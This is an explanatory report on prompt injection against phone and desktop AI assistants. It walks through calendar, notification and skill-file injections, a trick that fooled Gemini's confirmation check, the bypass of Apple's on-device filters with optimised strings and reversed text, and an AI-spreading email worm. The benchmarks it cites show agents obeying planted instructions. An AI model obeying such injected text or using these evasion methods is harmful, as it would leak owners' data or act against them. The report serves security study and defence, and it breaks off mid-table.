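The app makers had more than one motive. Banks worried about fraud if they couldn't tell an agent from a customer. Tencent and Alibaba, which owns Taobao, compete with ByteDance, and customers who shop through an assistant don't see the advertisements they would otherwise see while shopping. Prompt injection was at most a small part of the argument.

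The dispute continued when ByteDance launched a consumer version on 14 September 2026, which offered screen control only as a beta feature, according to Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*. ByteDance also published a protocol that lets developers refuse all automation or forbid particular actions, such as reading sensitive pages or deleting things. For 30 days, Doubao would in principle not operate any app that had not agreed. After that, ByteDance would gradually allow automation in apps that had not refused, based on an assessment of risk. 萬's *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入* reports that 155 apps had refused by the end of the 30 days, including 66 from Tencent and its affiliates and 23 from Alibaba and its affiliates. A week later, ByteDance was restricting Doubao in banking, payment and lending apps on its own initiative, 최's *'14억의 AI비서' 中 더우바오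 금융 앱 제한, 계좌 사고 우려에 제동* reports.

These refusals limit what an attacker could do with an injected instruction. If Doubao won't operate a bank's app, for example, injected text can't make it empty an account. The refusals do less to keep outside text from reaching the assistant. A notification from an app whose developer has refused could still appear on the screen while Doubao works in another app, and 최 notes that notifications and login codes sent by text message may be exposed in this way. Google's preview starts with a short list of permitted apps, whereas ByteDance will eventually assume consent unless a developer refuses, which will expose more apps, particularly small ones whose developers have never heard of the protocol.

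### How memory makes an injection last

An injected instruction normally stops having any effect when the conversation ends, but it can last longer if the assistant stores it and reads it again. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen.

In *retrieval-dependent persistence*, the instruction stays in an email, document or calendar entry and returns whenever the assistant retrieves that item, so the attacker depends on the owner asking about something related. In *retrieval-independent persistence*, the instruction is stored in the assistant's long-term memory, such as the "saved information" in Gemini or the "memories" in ChatGPT. The software adds this memory to later conversations regardless of topic, so the instruction returns every time until someone deletes it.

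Injected instructions can carry over from one conversation to another through features that aren't designed as memory. Apple uses the example of a timer with a label. Setting a timer can't do much harm by itself, so it seems safe to allow without confirmation. But an injected instruction could make the assistant write further instructions into the label, which enters a new conversation when the owner later asks which timers are running. Apple therefore considers it unsafe to always skip confirmation for timers.

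Persistence also raises the chance that a weak attack eventually works. If an instruction succeeds with probability *p* each time the assistant reads it, and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* readings is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an injected instruction has a 2% chance of working each time the assistant reads it, and each reading is independent, it has a 45% chance of working at least once in thirty readings. The true figure is probably lower, since a model that ignores a piece of text once is likely to ignore it again.

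Some makers are expanding their assistants' memory. On the first Doubao phone, memory was off by default and stored on the phone. The consumer version has local memory as one of its main features. Local storage helps with privacy, but it doesn't stop the assistant from reading an injected instruction saved in memory.

### What changes when the model runs on the device

An on-device model runs on the phone, computer or car rather than on a remote server. This is better for privacy because the model can process the owner's messages without them leaving the device. Doubao, by contrast, uploads an image of the screen at each step when a task requires planning, although an industry expert cited by Sacks said that the servers don't store the images. Apple says that Siri AI's models run partly on the device and partly on servers that don't keep the owner's data, while the Spotlight index and the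 App Toolbox work entirely on the device.

None of this stops a model from following a stranger's instructions. An on-device model also receives the owner's request and the stranger's text as one sequence. Similarly, Sullivan points out that encryption protects data in storage and in transit but can't stop an assistant from misusing its access. If an injected instruction makes the assistant send a private photo to an attacker, the photo leaves the phone as an ordinary message, even if the model never contacted a server. The RSAC researchers reported getting past the safeguards of Apple's on-device model in 76% of their tests.

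A company can update a model on its own servers for everyone at once, but a fix to an on-device model or the software around it reaches only the owners who install an update. Fox News reports that the RSAC researchers told Apple about their findings on 15 October 2025 and that Apple later strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. Devices on earlier versions would not have those changes. An attacker can also practise on an on-device model without sending a company's servers thousands of suspicious requests that someone might notice.

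### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has developed into something like malware, and they call it *promptware*. A kill chain, in computer security, is the sequence of stages that an attack passes through. The idea is that defenders can stop the attack by breaking the chain at any stage it needs. The paper, from January 2026, lists 36 studies and incidents since February 2023 and marks the stages that each one reached. Adding up the entries gives these totals:

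| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | the malicious text reaches the model | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | the text gets the model past its safety training or its developer's rules | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | the injected text makes the model find out what data and tools it has | 1 |
| Persistence | the instruction survives for later use | 17 |
| Command and control | the attacker sends new instructions to the compromised assistant | 2 |
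| Lateral movement | the attack spreads to other apps, agents or people | 11 |
| Actions on objective | the attacker gets the result, such as stolen data | 36 |

The paper gives different figures for how many cases reached four or more stages. The abstract gives at least 21, the introduction gives at least 15, and the breakdown by period adds up to 22. The introduction may count only the 15 cases from 2025 and January 2026.

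The count also includes borderline cases. Nine of the 17 cases of persistence are retrieval-dependent, which can mean only that a malicious email stayed in the inbox. Without those nine, the number of cases with four or more stages falls from 22 to 17. Some entries under privilege escalation describe only an assistant retrieving a document or calling a tool automatically, although the paper uses the term to mean jailbreaking.

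Brodt and colleagues see a clear trend towards longer attacks. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of the twelve from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 since then. The rise from 58% in 2024 to 71% since then is small for so few cases. They also chose prominent cases, and a simple attack that made news in 2023 would hardly be worth publishing now. Only one of the 36 targets was a phone assistant, so we can't tell from the list how common such attacks are on phones.

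Some promptware behaves like worms and remotely controlled malware. In 2024 researchers demonstrated an email worm, Morris II, which made an assistant copy the malicious prompt into outgoing mail, where other people's assistants could read it. In another demonstration, ChatGPT stored an instruction in its memory to keep fetching new commands from a page that the attacker controlled.

But malware runs the same way every time, while an injected prompt may work once and fail the next time. The paper lists this unpredictability as a difference between prompt injection and other kinds of injection. Antivirus software can look for known malicious files, but an attacker can reword a prompt endlessly. Promptware also has no effect unless an assistant reads it, and it can only do what that assistant is able to do. Several attacks on the list got around this limit by making an agent run ordinary malware,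 which then took over the attack.

The analogy is weakest for privilege escalation. Ordinary malware escalates its privileges by gaining powers it didn't have before. A built-in assistant can already read mail and send messages, and its safety training doesn't forbid either. Brodt and colleagues accept that initial access may be enough when an attacker wants something the model would do anyway. On a phone, that covers a lot of what an attacker might want. The confused deputy is the better comparison here, because the attacker uses permissions the assistant already has.

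Lateral movement is where the comparison with malware matters most for exposure. The exposure formula treats the number of malicious items as something attackers decide. If assistants can pass an attack on, each success also creates new malicious items. Whether it spreads by itself depends on the average number of new successes that each success causes:

*R* = copies sent × share that another assistant reads × attack success rate

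Suppose an infected assistant sends the malicious message to 50 contacts, their assistants read 40% of the copies, and 2% of the copies read succeed. Each infected assistant then infects 0.4 others on average (*R* = 0.4), and the worm dies out. With a success rate of 10%, *R* is 2, and the worm spreads until there are no new people to reach. Requiring confirmation before every message would reduce the number of copies sent, if owners read the request before tapping "yes".

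## What have attacks on phone assistants achieved?

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) made Gemini on an Android phone open the windows of a flat, stream video of the owner over Zoom and send the titles of the owner's meetings to an outside server. They attacked their own accounts on the Gemini website, the Gemini phone app and a version of Google Assistant that also ran on Gemini.

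### Calendar invitations

The attacker needs only the victim's email address. In most of the attacks, he sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The instructions take effect only when the victim asks about upcoming events and Gemini reads the title. Google lets users choose whether invitations are added to their calendar from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have replied. The stricter settings would stop most strangers but not a colleague or a former partner. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default, but they have no figures for this.

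Google had tried to keep one part of Gemini from misusing another. A main model, the orchestrator, received the owner's requests and passed work to specialised agents for the calendar, email or smart-home devices. The calendar agent couldn't start the smart-home agent, and each agent kept its working text to itself. But the calendar agent's output, including the title of the invitation, went back to the orchestrator. The injected text told Gemini to wait until the owner said something like "thanks". When the owner did, the orchestrator called the smart-home agent, which opened the windows.

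The researchers sort their 14 attacks into five classes and give each attack a risk score:

| Class | How it works | Effects, with risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | changes what Gemini says in one conversation | abuse read aloud (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | stores an instruction for later conversations | disinformation (low) |
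| Tool misuse | uses a tool of the agent that read the text | deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | calls a different Gemini agent | opening windows (critical), switching on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | opens another app on the phone | downloading a file (medium), locating the owner (high), streaming video (critical), stealing meeting titles (very high), stealing email (critical), a worm (critical) |

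The attacks in the last class worked only on Android, where Gemini could open web addresses and other apps. To steal meeting titles, the researchers used one invitation to make Gemini write an address containing them and a second to make it open that address. Six titles reached a server that logged the request. In the Zoom attack, Gemini opened a meeting link, and the Zoom app then used the camera under its own permission. This extends the confused deputy problem, because the attacker uses the permissions of an app that never read the malicious text.

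The evidence is weaker for some of the 14 attacks than for others. The researchers did not repeat the disinformation attack, because Johann Rehberger, another security researcher, had already demonstrated it. They argue that phishing would work because Gemini had shown the owner a link to a Kickstarter project, and the link could as easily have led to a fake login page. The worm would steal email and send new messages to the victim's contacts, but they describe no run in which it spread. They recorded videos of the other attacks succeeding but did not report how often attempts failed. The videos prove that those attacks were possible on a product people were using in early 2025, when Gemini ran on models such as 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, but without a failure rate we can't tell how many invitations an attacker would have had to send.

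### What "73% High-Critical" measures

The paper's most quoted finding is that 73% of the threats pose a "High-Critical" risk to users. Nassi and colleagues combined a score for impact with a score for likelihood, using a method they adapted from the car cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

The impact is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, physical or mental, and loss of privacy. Opening the windows costs the owner nothing and is easy to reverse, but it gets the top score, critical, because someone could photograph the owner at home. The likelihood is the average of six marks from 0 to 3. By the paper's definitions, most of the attacks get

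(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

The attacker needs an ordinary laptop (scored 3), the skills of a computer science graduate (2), the victim's email address (2) and less than a day to prepare (3). They can attack at any time (3) and rely on a common request, such as asking about meetings (2). A score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". Phishing scores lower because the victim must also type in a password or card number.

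None of the six marks measures how often the model obeys. An invitation that fooled Gemini once in a hundred attempts would get the same likelihood score as one that worked every time, so "very likely" means something closer to "easy to try". A table then combines the likelihood and impact scores into a risk rating. A very likely attack is a critical risk if its impact is critical and a medium risk if its impact is minor.

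The 73% is a share of the threats the researchers chose to list, not of users or attempted attacks. Adding five pranks with a minor impact would have lowered it to about 50%. The figure is also slightly too high, probably because the researchers counted the Zoom attack twice. They class four threats as critical, two as very high and four as high, which makes 10 out of 14, or 71%. Their summary table has 15 rows because it lists the Zoom attack once for invitations and once for email, and 11 out of 15 is 73%.

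They then scored the risks again on the assumption that Gemini had five defences. These were stricter isolation between agents, simple checks on inputs and outputs, a comparison of what the assistant does with and without the outside text, confirmation before actions that follow from outside text, and a limit on chains of tool calls. To get past all five, they judged, an attacker would need a cluster of graphics processors, a doctorate in AI, inside knowledge of the defences and months of work. The likelihood falls to

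(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

which is "unlikely", since the cut-off is 1.2. No threat is then above medium: six are medium, four low and four very low. This depends heavily on judgement. If the attacker needed only weeks instead of months, the average would be 1.33, and all six medium risks would be high.

The five defences behind the new scores are the researchers' own proposals and only partly match Google's, although the abstract presents the scores as a response to "deployed mitigations". Google listed confirmations for sensitive actions, better handling of suspicious web addresses, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google says it reran the researchers' prompts, with variations, and that its defences held. Nassi and colleagues report no new attacks on the repaired Gemini, so their lower scores predict how hard such attacks would be.

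### Notifications and a misdirected "yes"

That forecast did not hold up well. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, got past the new defences, apparently by trial and error and without a cluster of processors. SafeBreach reported the flaw to Google six months after reporting the first set.

This time the malicious text arrived in a notification. Gemini on Android can read the owner's notifications aloud, so an attacker could use any app that lets strangers send messages, such as WhatsApp, Slack or SMS. Voice made the attack easier because Gemini opens the microphone after asking a question aloud, and most people answer.

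The old trick of waiting for the owner to say "thanks" failed every time. But SafeBreach found that Gemini would still open the windows if it had just asked whether it should and the owner said yes. SafeBreach concluded that Google's check probably compared Gemini's last output with the owner's reply. An attacker would therefore have to make Gemini ask the question without letting the owner understand it, and SafeBreach found two ways to do this:

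- Gemini asked about the windows in Chinese, then asked in English whether the owner needed anything else. An owner who spoke no Chinese would probably take the first question for a glitch and answer the second.
- Gemini put the question about the windows in the text of a link. It displayed such text without reading it aloud, so someone driving would hear only a harmless question, such as whether they were still there.

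SafeBreach calls this *Fake Context Alignment*, and the final version of the attack put the Chinese question inside the silent link. The owner said yes, but to a different question. Google's check treated the reply as consent because both questions were in the record of the conversation, and it could not detect which one the owner had heard or understood.

With this method, SafeBreach reproduced almost all of the earlier study's effects and added some new ones. Gemini saved a false name for the owner in its long-term memory and scheduled a task to read the owner's recent messages every day at 8 p.m., neither of which had worked in the earlier study. Brodt and colleagues call this kind of persistence retrieval-independent, because the attacker no longer needs the owner to open the original message.

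The Zoom attack now needed a redirect, because Gemini had begun to check web addresses against Google's list of unsafe sites. Gemini still followed a redirect from a site that had passed the check. For the video, SafeBreach set the test phone to treat safebreach.com as a server on the local network, so the real website never redirected anyone. A real attacker would need to control a site with a clean record. SafeBreach argues that this is easy because Google eventually treats a harmless site as safe.

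The attack that may worry ordinary users most didn't require Gemini to use any tools. SafeBreach made Gemini announce a fake message from a real contact. The attacker didn't need to know the contact's name, because the injected text included an instruction to use the first real name among the notifications. Someone driving to work might hear that her manager wants a document uploaded to a certain folder. She could check the phone's screen, but people mostly ask for messages to be read aloud when they can't look. Asking her for confirmation wouldn't help either, because Gemini takes no action that she could refuse.

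Like the earlier study, SafeBreach published videos but no count of attempts. Some of its larger claims are inferences. It says a false memory planted through a phone could affect the owner's tablet and smart speaker. This follows from Google storing memory by account, but SafeBreach describes no test on a second device. It also says faked messages could reach millions of people. Attackers could send that many, but we don't know how many would work. Google had improved its classifier by November 2025, before SafeBreach published. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports no evidence of real-world use.

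### Apple's on-device model

The research on Apple reports a success rate, but for a much narrower target. Apple includes a small language model in its operating systems and lets app developers use it. RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, published in April 2026, details the attack on this model's safeguards. RSAC worked out that the operating system checks the model's input and output, and blocks the call if it finds anything unsafe. An attacker therefore had to take control of the model and hide the result from both checks.

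For the first part, RSAC used a *Neural Exec*, a string found by an optimisation program that looks like gibberish but makes a model follow whatever instruction comes with it. The attacker can reuse the string with a new instruction, and it works in the middle of ordinary text. For the second part, RSAC had the model write the forbidden words backwards, with a Unicode character, meant for languages such as Arabic, that displays text from right to left. The filters didn't recognise the reversed words, but a person would see them in the normal order.

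Each test combined three randomly chosen parts: a task such as correcting spelling, an offensive or harmful sentence for the model to produce, and Wikipedia paragraphs to surround the attack. RSAC ran 100 combinations through Apple's interface, and the attack succeeded in 76. If those combinations were a fair sample, the true success rate for this attack on this version of the model was probably between 67% and 83%.

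RSAC showed that hidden text could make the model produce a sentence of the attacker's choice. In its printed example, the sentence insults the user. RSAC did not need a real app for this, and the one in its scenario, which automates tasks using emails, web pages and PDFs, is imaginary.

RSAC makes its more alarming claims in a companion article, *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, which warns that an attacker "might be able" to reach health data in the fitness app SmartGym or family videos in the editing app VLLO. RSAC doesn't describe an attack on either. For the data to leak, the app would have to meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, and an app that only uses the model to suggest a workout may not. The technical report is more careful, and says the impact depends on what data and functions the developer has connected to the model and on any defences they have added.

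The companion article also estimates, from review counts in Apple's app store, that between 100,000 and 1 million people were using apps that could expose the flaw. Press reports gave a much larger figure of 200 million capable devices, which RSAC's article also presents as its own estimate.

RSAC tested the bare model, without Siri's tools, its confirmation requests or the owner's messages, so the 76% is not the chance of hijacking Siri. The test was harder than a real attack in one way, because a request to forward a photo contains no offensive words and so might not need to evade the filters. It was easier in another, because the model only had to repeat a sentence, while finding and sending a photo takes an agent several steps, any of which can fail.

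### Agents that operate the screen

Controlled tests of agents that tap and type on a phone come closest to measuring whether an injected instruction leads to an action. The agents are research software or models that researchers connected to a phone themselves, so they usually lack the confirmations and classifiers of a commercial assistant.

Deivasigamani and colleagues, who planted instructions in nine places on Android, ran 420 trials on physical phones. They tested two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The owner's request was always harmless, such as summarising a grocery list. In eight of the nine places, the injected text told the agent to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in the answer. A build number is worthless to a thief, but the agent could only get it by leaving its task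 and entering another app. The researchers also recorded whether the agent took the instruction into its plan and whether it began to act on it:

| Framework and model | Took the instruction into its plan | Took an unauthorised action | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma 4 | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| MobileRun, Qwen 3.6 | 58% | 56% | 54% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen 3.6 | 33% | 28% | 15% |

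The last row shows why the final success rate can mislead. Nearly half of the unauthorised actions in that row did not achieve the attacker's goal, but an agent has already failed if it opens the settings when someone asks about a web page.

The ninth attack skews the comparison between frameworks. It changed a stored guide that the agent consults while planning, and only MobileRun has such guides. The attack worked every time. Without it, the attack success rates against MobileRun fall to 80% with Gemma 4 and 49% with Qwen 3.6. Mobile-Use still resists attacks better, by only five percentage points with Gemma 4 but by more with Qwen 3.6.

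Attack success also depended on where the text appeared. With Qwen 3.6 on MobileRun, an overlay from another app succeeded in 5% of trials, a notification in 25%, and an extra item in a grocery list in 90%. The agent had been asked to summarise the list, so it may have treated fetching one more item for it as part of the task. On Mobile-Use, the grocery list attack never succeeded against the same model, but text in a web page's terms and conditions succeeded in four of five trials. Giving the agent screenshots as well as the accessibility tree had no consistent effect. On MobileRun, it lowered the attack success rate in three of the four comparisons and raised it slightly in the other.

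Each combination of place, model and settings had only five trials. An agent that resisted all five could still fail more than a third of the time, so a zero for an individual place is weak evidence of safety. The phones also kept some traces of earlier trials, such as open settings pages, which may have made later attacks easier.

In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more models and a wider range of harms. They wrote 142 tasks in 13 Android apps and ran them on emulated phones. They placed malicious text in messages, web pages, social posts, stored records such as invoices and calendar entries, and the output of outside tools. A program then checked the phone to see, for example, whether an email had gone to the attacker, and a language model judged the unclear cases.

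Attack success rates ranged from 40.4% against MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised in operating screens, to 66.9% against Gemini 3 Pro. The rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 47.5%. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late 2025, so these rates don't describe the newest models. Attacks placed in messages such as email and SMS worked well against all the general-purpose models, while those placed in tool output worked least well. In the main runs, the agents had no special warning about outside text. Adding one for two of the models lowered the attack success rate by about 15 percentage points, but the agents also abandoned many more tasks.

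More capable agents were not safer. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at navigating the apps to reach the planted text, and also the most likely to follow its instructions. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in the smaller Gemini 3 Flash raised the attack success rate from 51.2% to 57.9%, mostly because the model partly carried out the instructions when it would otherwise have given up.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents using a set of 1,111 samples with attacks hidden in user-generated content. Success varied most with the attacker's goal, then with the app. The model mattered less, with only small differences between the agents. Attacks succeeded more often in apps full of posts or product listings, such as Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, than in chat and media apps such as WhatsApp and Spotify. Deivasigamani and colleagues, by contrast, found a large difference between their two models. The studies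 covered only five agents and two models, so they don't establish how much a phone maker could gain by choosing a better model.

### An adaptive attacker

Most benchmarks use attacks that researchers wrote in advance. In *MobileProbe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that adapts its attacks to the agent it targets. It watches an agent carry out a task, finds a screen where malicious text might change an important decision, and writes a first set of attacks. It then tries them, examines how the agent reacted and rewrites the best ones, making up to 15 tries per task. The researchers tested three agents on 83 attack cases in 12 apps.

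Fixed templates from earlier benchmarks succeeded in 6.8% of cases against an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a researcher who tested only with them might have called the agent fairly safe. The adaptive system succeeded in 85.1% of cases against the same agent, with the same tasks and the malicious text on the same screens.

Some of the gap comes from having more tries. Attacks that a language model wrote in a single attempt succeeded in 8% of cases. If every try had an independent 8% chance, 15 tries would reach 71%. But the rewriting must also matter, because another automated method with the same budget reached only 56.6%.

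A real attacker can't watch a stranger's phone and try again 15 times. He could buy the same kind of phone and practise, but he would still have to guess what the victim will ask. Jin and colleagues chose the tasks and knew which screens the agent would probably visit.

The fixed templates succeeded against GUI-Owl, a model small enough to run on a phone, in 34.5% of cases, five times the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The adaptive system succeeded against both models in 85.1% of cases. So a stronger model may resist fixed templates better but give its owner little protection against adaptive attacks.

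Successful attacks were often hard to notice because the agent still finished its owner's task. In successful attacks meant to steal data or make an unauthorised change, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 68.1% of the tasks it would normally have completed, and GUI-Owl finished 46.4%. The owner of the more capable agent, Gemini, therefore had less reason to suspect anything.

The 85.1% combines two different kinds of attack. In 44 of the 83 cases, the malicious text was in a message or post that anyone could write, and the success rate was 81.8%. In the other 39, it was in a fake dialog box inside an unofficial copy of an app, which the owner would first have to install. These attacks counted as successful if the agent pressed "Accept", and their success rate was 88.9%. Some of the attacks through messages were meant to stop the agent from finishing its task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 45% of tasks without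 any attack, so a few of the successes may have been ordinary failures. The researchers scored the templates in the same way and found low rates, which suggests that ordinary failures had little effect on the results.

### Why the success rates can't be compared

All of these studies concern indirect prompt injection, and the researchers made sure the assistant read the malicious text, for example by asking about meetings just after sending the invitation. Their rates therefore measure at most the attack success rate, the last term of the exposure formula, and not how often real phones read malicious text.

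Even as attack success rates, the figures measure different things:

| Study | Target | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nassi and colleagues | Gemini, as people used it in early 2025 | the effect appears in a demonstration | none given |
| SafeBreach | Gemini with Google's first repairs | the effect appears in a demonstration | none given |
| RSAC | Apple's on-device model, without an app | the model produces a chosen sentence | 76% |
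| Deivasigamani and colleagues | two frameworks, two models | the agent reveals the build number | 15–82% |
| Chen and colleagues | six agents | the agent carries out at least part of the attack | 40–67% |
| Jin and colleagues | three agents | the attack reaches its goal within 15 tries | 85–86% |

*Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), an earlier benchmark of seven phone agents, instead reported a "misleading rate", which measures how far an agent departs from the intended behaviour to follow misleading content.

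An attack's success rate depends as much on which runs are counted as on how success is defined. Chen and colleagues leave out runs in which the agent never reached the malicious text, because an agent that gets lost on the way hasn't resisted anything. That is sensible for measuring resistance, but a measure of exposure should include those runs, because an owner whose agent gets lost is also safe from the attack. Including them lowers the rate for MAI-UI-8B from 40% to 25%, but the rate for Gemini 3 Pro only from 67% to 61%. Jin and colleagues count such runs, but place the malicious text so that the agent rarely misses it. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the text in 4.8% of cases with the adaptive system, compared with 13.3% when an expert chose the screens in advance.

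None of these studies measured the attack success rate that the exposure formula needs for phones. Nassi and colleagues and SafeBreach attacked the assistant that people have but did not count their failed attempts. The benchmarks include failed attacks, but they tested agents without a phone maker's defences, so even a laboratory agent that uses a Gemini model differs from the Gemini assistant on a phone. To measure the rate for the phone assistant, researchers would have to send a fixed set of messages to phones with the current version, count how many worked, and repeat the test whenever Google changed the model or its classifiers.

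## What are the risks on desktop operating systems?

An agent can do more damage on a desktop than on a phone because desktop systems separate programs less strictly. Phone apps run in sandboxes, but a traditional Windows program runs with the permissions of whoever started it and can usually read all of that person's documents. Commands from an agent can inherit the same permissions, as Exame's *A nova era do Windows* (2026) points out.

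An agent that can read a user's files can see both private data, such as tax returns in the Documents folder, and text written by strangers, such as files in the Downloads folder. A browser exposes the agent to untrusted content from the whole web and gives it a way to send data out. A desktop agent with access to files and a browser therefore meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, even without access to email.

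If the agent can also run programs, the attacker may only have to fool it once. After the agent downloads and starts a malicious program, the attacker has ordinary malware on the computer and no longer needs the model.

### Copilot Actions and the agent workspace

Microsoft began offering an agent of this kind, Copilot Actions, on 17 November 2025 to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test early versions of Windows. The owner describes a task, and the agent attempts it by clicking, typing and scrolling in desktop and web applications. The examples in Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows Copilot Actions begins rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2025) include sorting holiday photos, tidying the Downloads folder and extracting information from a PDF.

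The agent works in its own Windows session, separate from the owner's. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the support page for the feature, calls this session an *agent workspace*. The agent has its own Windows account and desktop there, so it can work while the owner uses the computer for something else. Windows treats the agent's account as a second user, so an owner who tried to shut down during a task might see a warning that someone else was still using the PC. Microsoft chose a separate session because it is more efficient for common tasks than a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), though a virtual machine would normally isolate the agent more thoroughly.

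The agent can get access to six folders in the owner's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. It can then read and change the files in them. It can also use any app available to all users and any folder open to every account on the computer.

Microsoft shipped all this switched off. Only an administrator can turn on the setting, called "experimental agentic features", and it then applies to everyone who uses that computer. At first, the only way to keep the agent out of the six folders was to turn the setting off again. A later preview build added a page for each agent, where the owner can always allow access, have Windows ask every time, or never allow it. This choice seems to cover the six folders as a group, so someone who wants help with Downloads would have to give the agent access to Documents as well. That fits poorly with Microsoft's principle that an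 agent's privileges should be granular, specific and limited in time.

On the support page, Microsoft also warns about cross-prompt injection. Malicious content in a document or an app's interface can override the agent's instructions, and the agent may then leak data or install malware. Copilot Actions reads the screen, so an attack can reach it through an app's interface even if every file on the computer is harmless.

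### What a separate account prevents

If the agent follows malicious instructions in a PDF in the Downloads folder, what the attacker gains depends on what the agent's account can access. The answers below are inferred from Microsoft's description of the design, not from tests.

| What the injected text tells the agent to do | Does the separate account prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Copy passwords or cookies from the owner's browser | Mostly, because browsers keep them in the owner's profile, outside the six folders |
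| Change system settings that need an administrator | Yes, unless an administrator approves the change or Windows has another flaw |
| Watch what the owner does on her own desktop | Mostly, because the workspace limits what the agent can see there |
| Upload a tax return from Documents | No, if the agent has access to the folder |
| Encrypt or delete the family photos | No, if the agent has access to the folder |
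| Leave a malicious program on the owner's Desktop | No, if the agent has access to the folder |

A malicious program on the Desktop could also defeat the separation if the owner double-clicks it, because it would then run with the owner's permissions, which the agent can't give it.

The separate account therefore does not solve the confused-deputy problem, since an attacker can still use an injected instruction to misuse whatever the owner has let the agent access. It should help after an attack, because Microsoft wants every action by an agent to be distinguishable from the user's own, so an investigator could work out whether the user or the agent sent a file.

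### What had changed by late 2026

In June 2026, Microsoft's support page still described Copilot Actions and the agent workspace as previews. On 7 October, Microsoft announced a broader set of features, which *Microsoft insiste avec Copilot* says builds on Copilot Actions. With the owner's permission, Copilot would find, move and rename files and carry out other actions in Windows. Infobae's *Microsoft habilitó que Copilot busque, ordene y envíe archivos propios* (2026) describes three separate switches, for reading files and recent activity, for acting in Windows and for using on-device models.

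Most owners can't use these features yet. Microsoft said in October that they would reach Copilot+ PCs, which have dedicated AI hardware, in the coming months. At its Ignite conference in November, it still gave no release date for the file actions, according to TecnoAndroid's *Copilot potrà spostare e rinominare i file del PC con un comando*. Autopilot, a related agent that works continuously in the background, required Microsoft's early access programme, an extra licence or both, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026). Exposure from Microsoft's own desktop agents is therefore probably still small, however often attacks succeed.

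The new file actions have narrower permissions than Copilot Actions in one respect. In the demonstration at Ignite, Copilot asked for access for that conversation only, and there was no button to grant it permanently. It then opened eight PDFs to identify them, moved them to a shared OneDrive folder, and listed each step next to an undo button. But the user grants access before Copilot reads the files, so if one of the PDFs had contained malicious instructions, the user would already have approved the access needed to carry them out. Undoing the move also wouldn't delete copies that other people had already downloaded.

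In a demonstration by Jacob Andreou, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, Autopilot asked for confirmation at a more useful moment. Andreou asked it to answer his accountant's request for tax documents. Autopilot found the files, renamed them, zipped them and drafted the email, then waited for his approval before sending it. The agent had finished reading by then, so a user who checked the recipient and the attachment could catch an attempt to steal files by email. The user would have to open the zip file to be sure, though, and someone who has just delegated collecting the documents may not bother.

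Andreou also said that Copilot would be able to control and change the same things he could as a user, always with permission, according to Computertrends' *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory*. That would give it access to much more than six folders. It is unclear whether Copilot will still work from a separate account.

Microsoft did finish one part of the system in October, a tool called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) for containing agents. Developers and administrators choose which files and network destinations an agent may use, and Windows enforces those rules outside the agent's control. The network limits are needed because folder permissions can't stop an agent that is allowed to read a tax return from uploading it. They help less when the attacker can use a permitted destination, such as the owner's email service. MXC also has a permissive mode that records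 forbidden access without blocking it, Exame reports, so the protection depends on how MXC is configured.

The first agents to support MXC include OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that companies will soon be able to manage the containers through Intune, Microsoft's system for administering office computers. But TecnoAndroid found no sign so far that the new file actions in the Copilot app use MXC. Codex on an office worker's computer may therefore run under tighter limits than the Copilot app on a home user's.

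### Skill-Inject

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how often desktop agents obey malicious instructions hidden in skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent how to do a particular kind of work. A skill is a folder of written instructions and sometimes scripts (small programs) that the agent can run. The agent sees a short description of each skill from the start and opens the full instructions when it judges them relevant. Users often download skills that strangers wrote, and few read them closely.

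Skills are hard to secure because the agent is supposed to follow them. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in an email, which should contain only data, but a skill consists entirely of instructions, so the agent has to identify any malicious ones.

The researchers tested three coding agents that can run programs, Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, each with several models. They combined 23 skills with malicious instructions and ordinary tasks to make 202 test cases. In 76 of these, the instruction was one that no agent should ever follow. For example, one skill for writing Python programs included plain-English instructions for a ransomware attack, presented as a security procedure. They told the agent to lock the user's documents with a password, send the password to an outside server and delete the originals.

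The table gives the results for such plainly harmful instructions. For the last column, the researchers put the same instruction in five positions in the skill file and counted the attack as a success if the agent obeyed at least once.

| Model | Success rate in a single run | At least one success in five positions |
|---|---|---|
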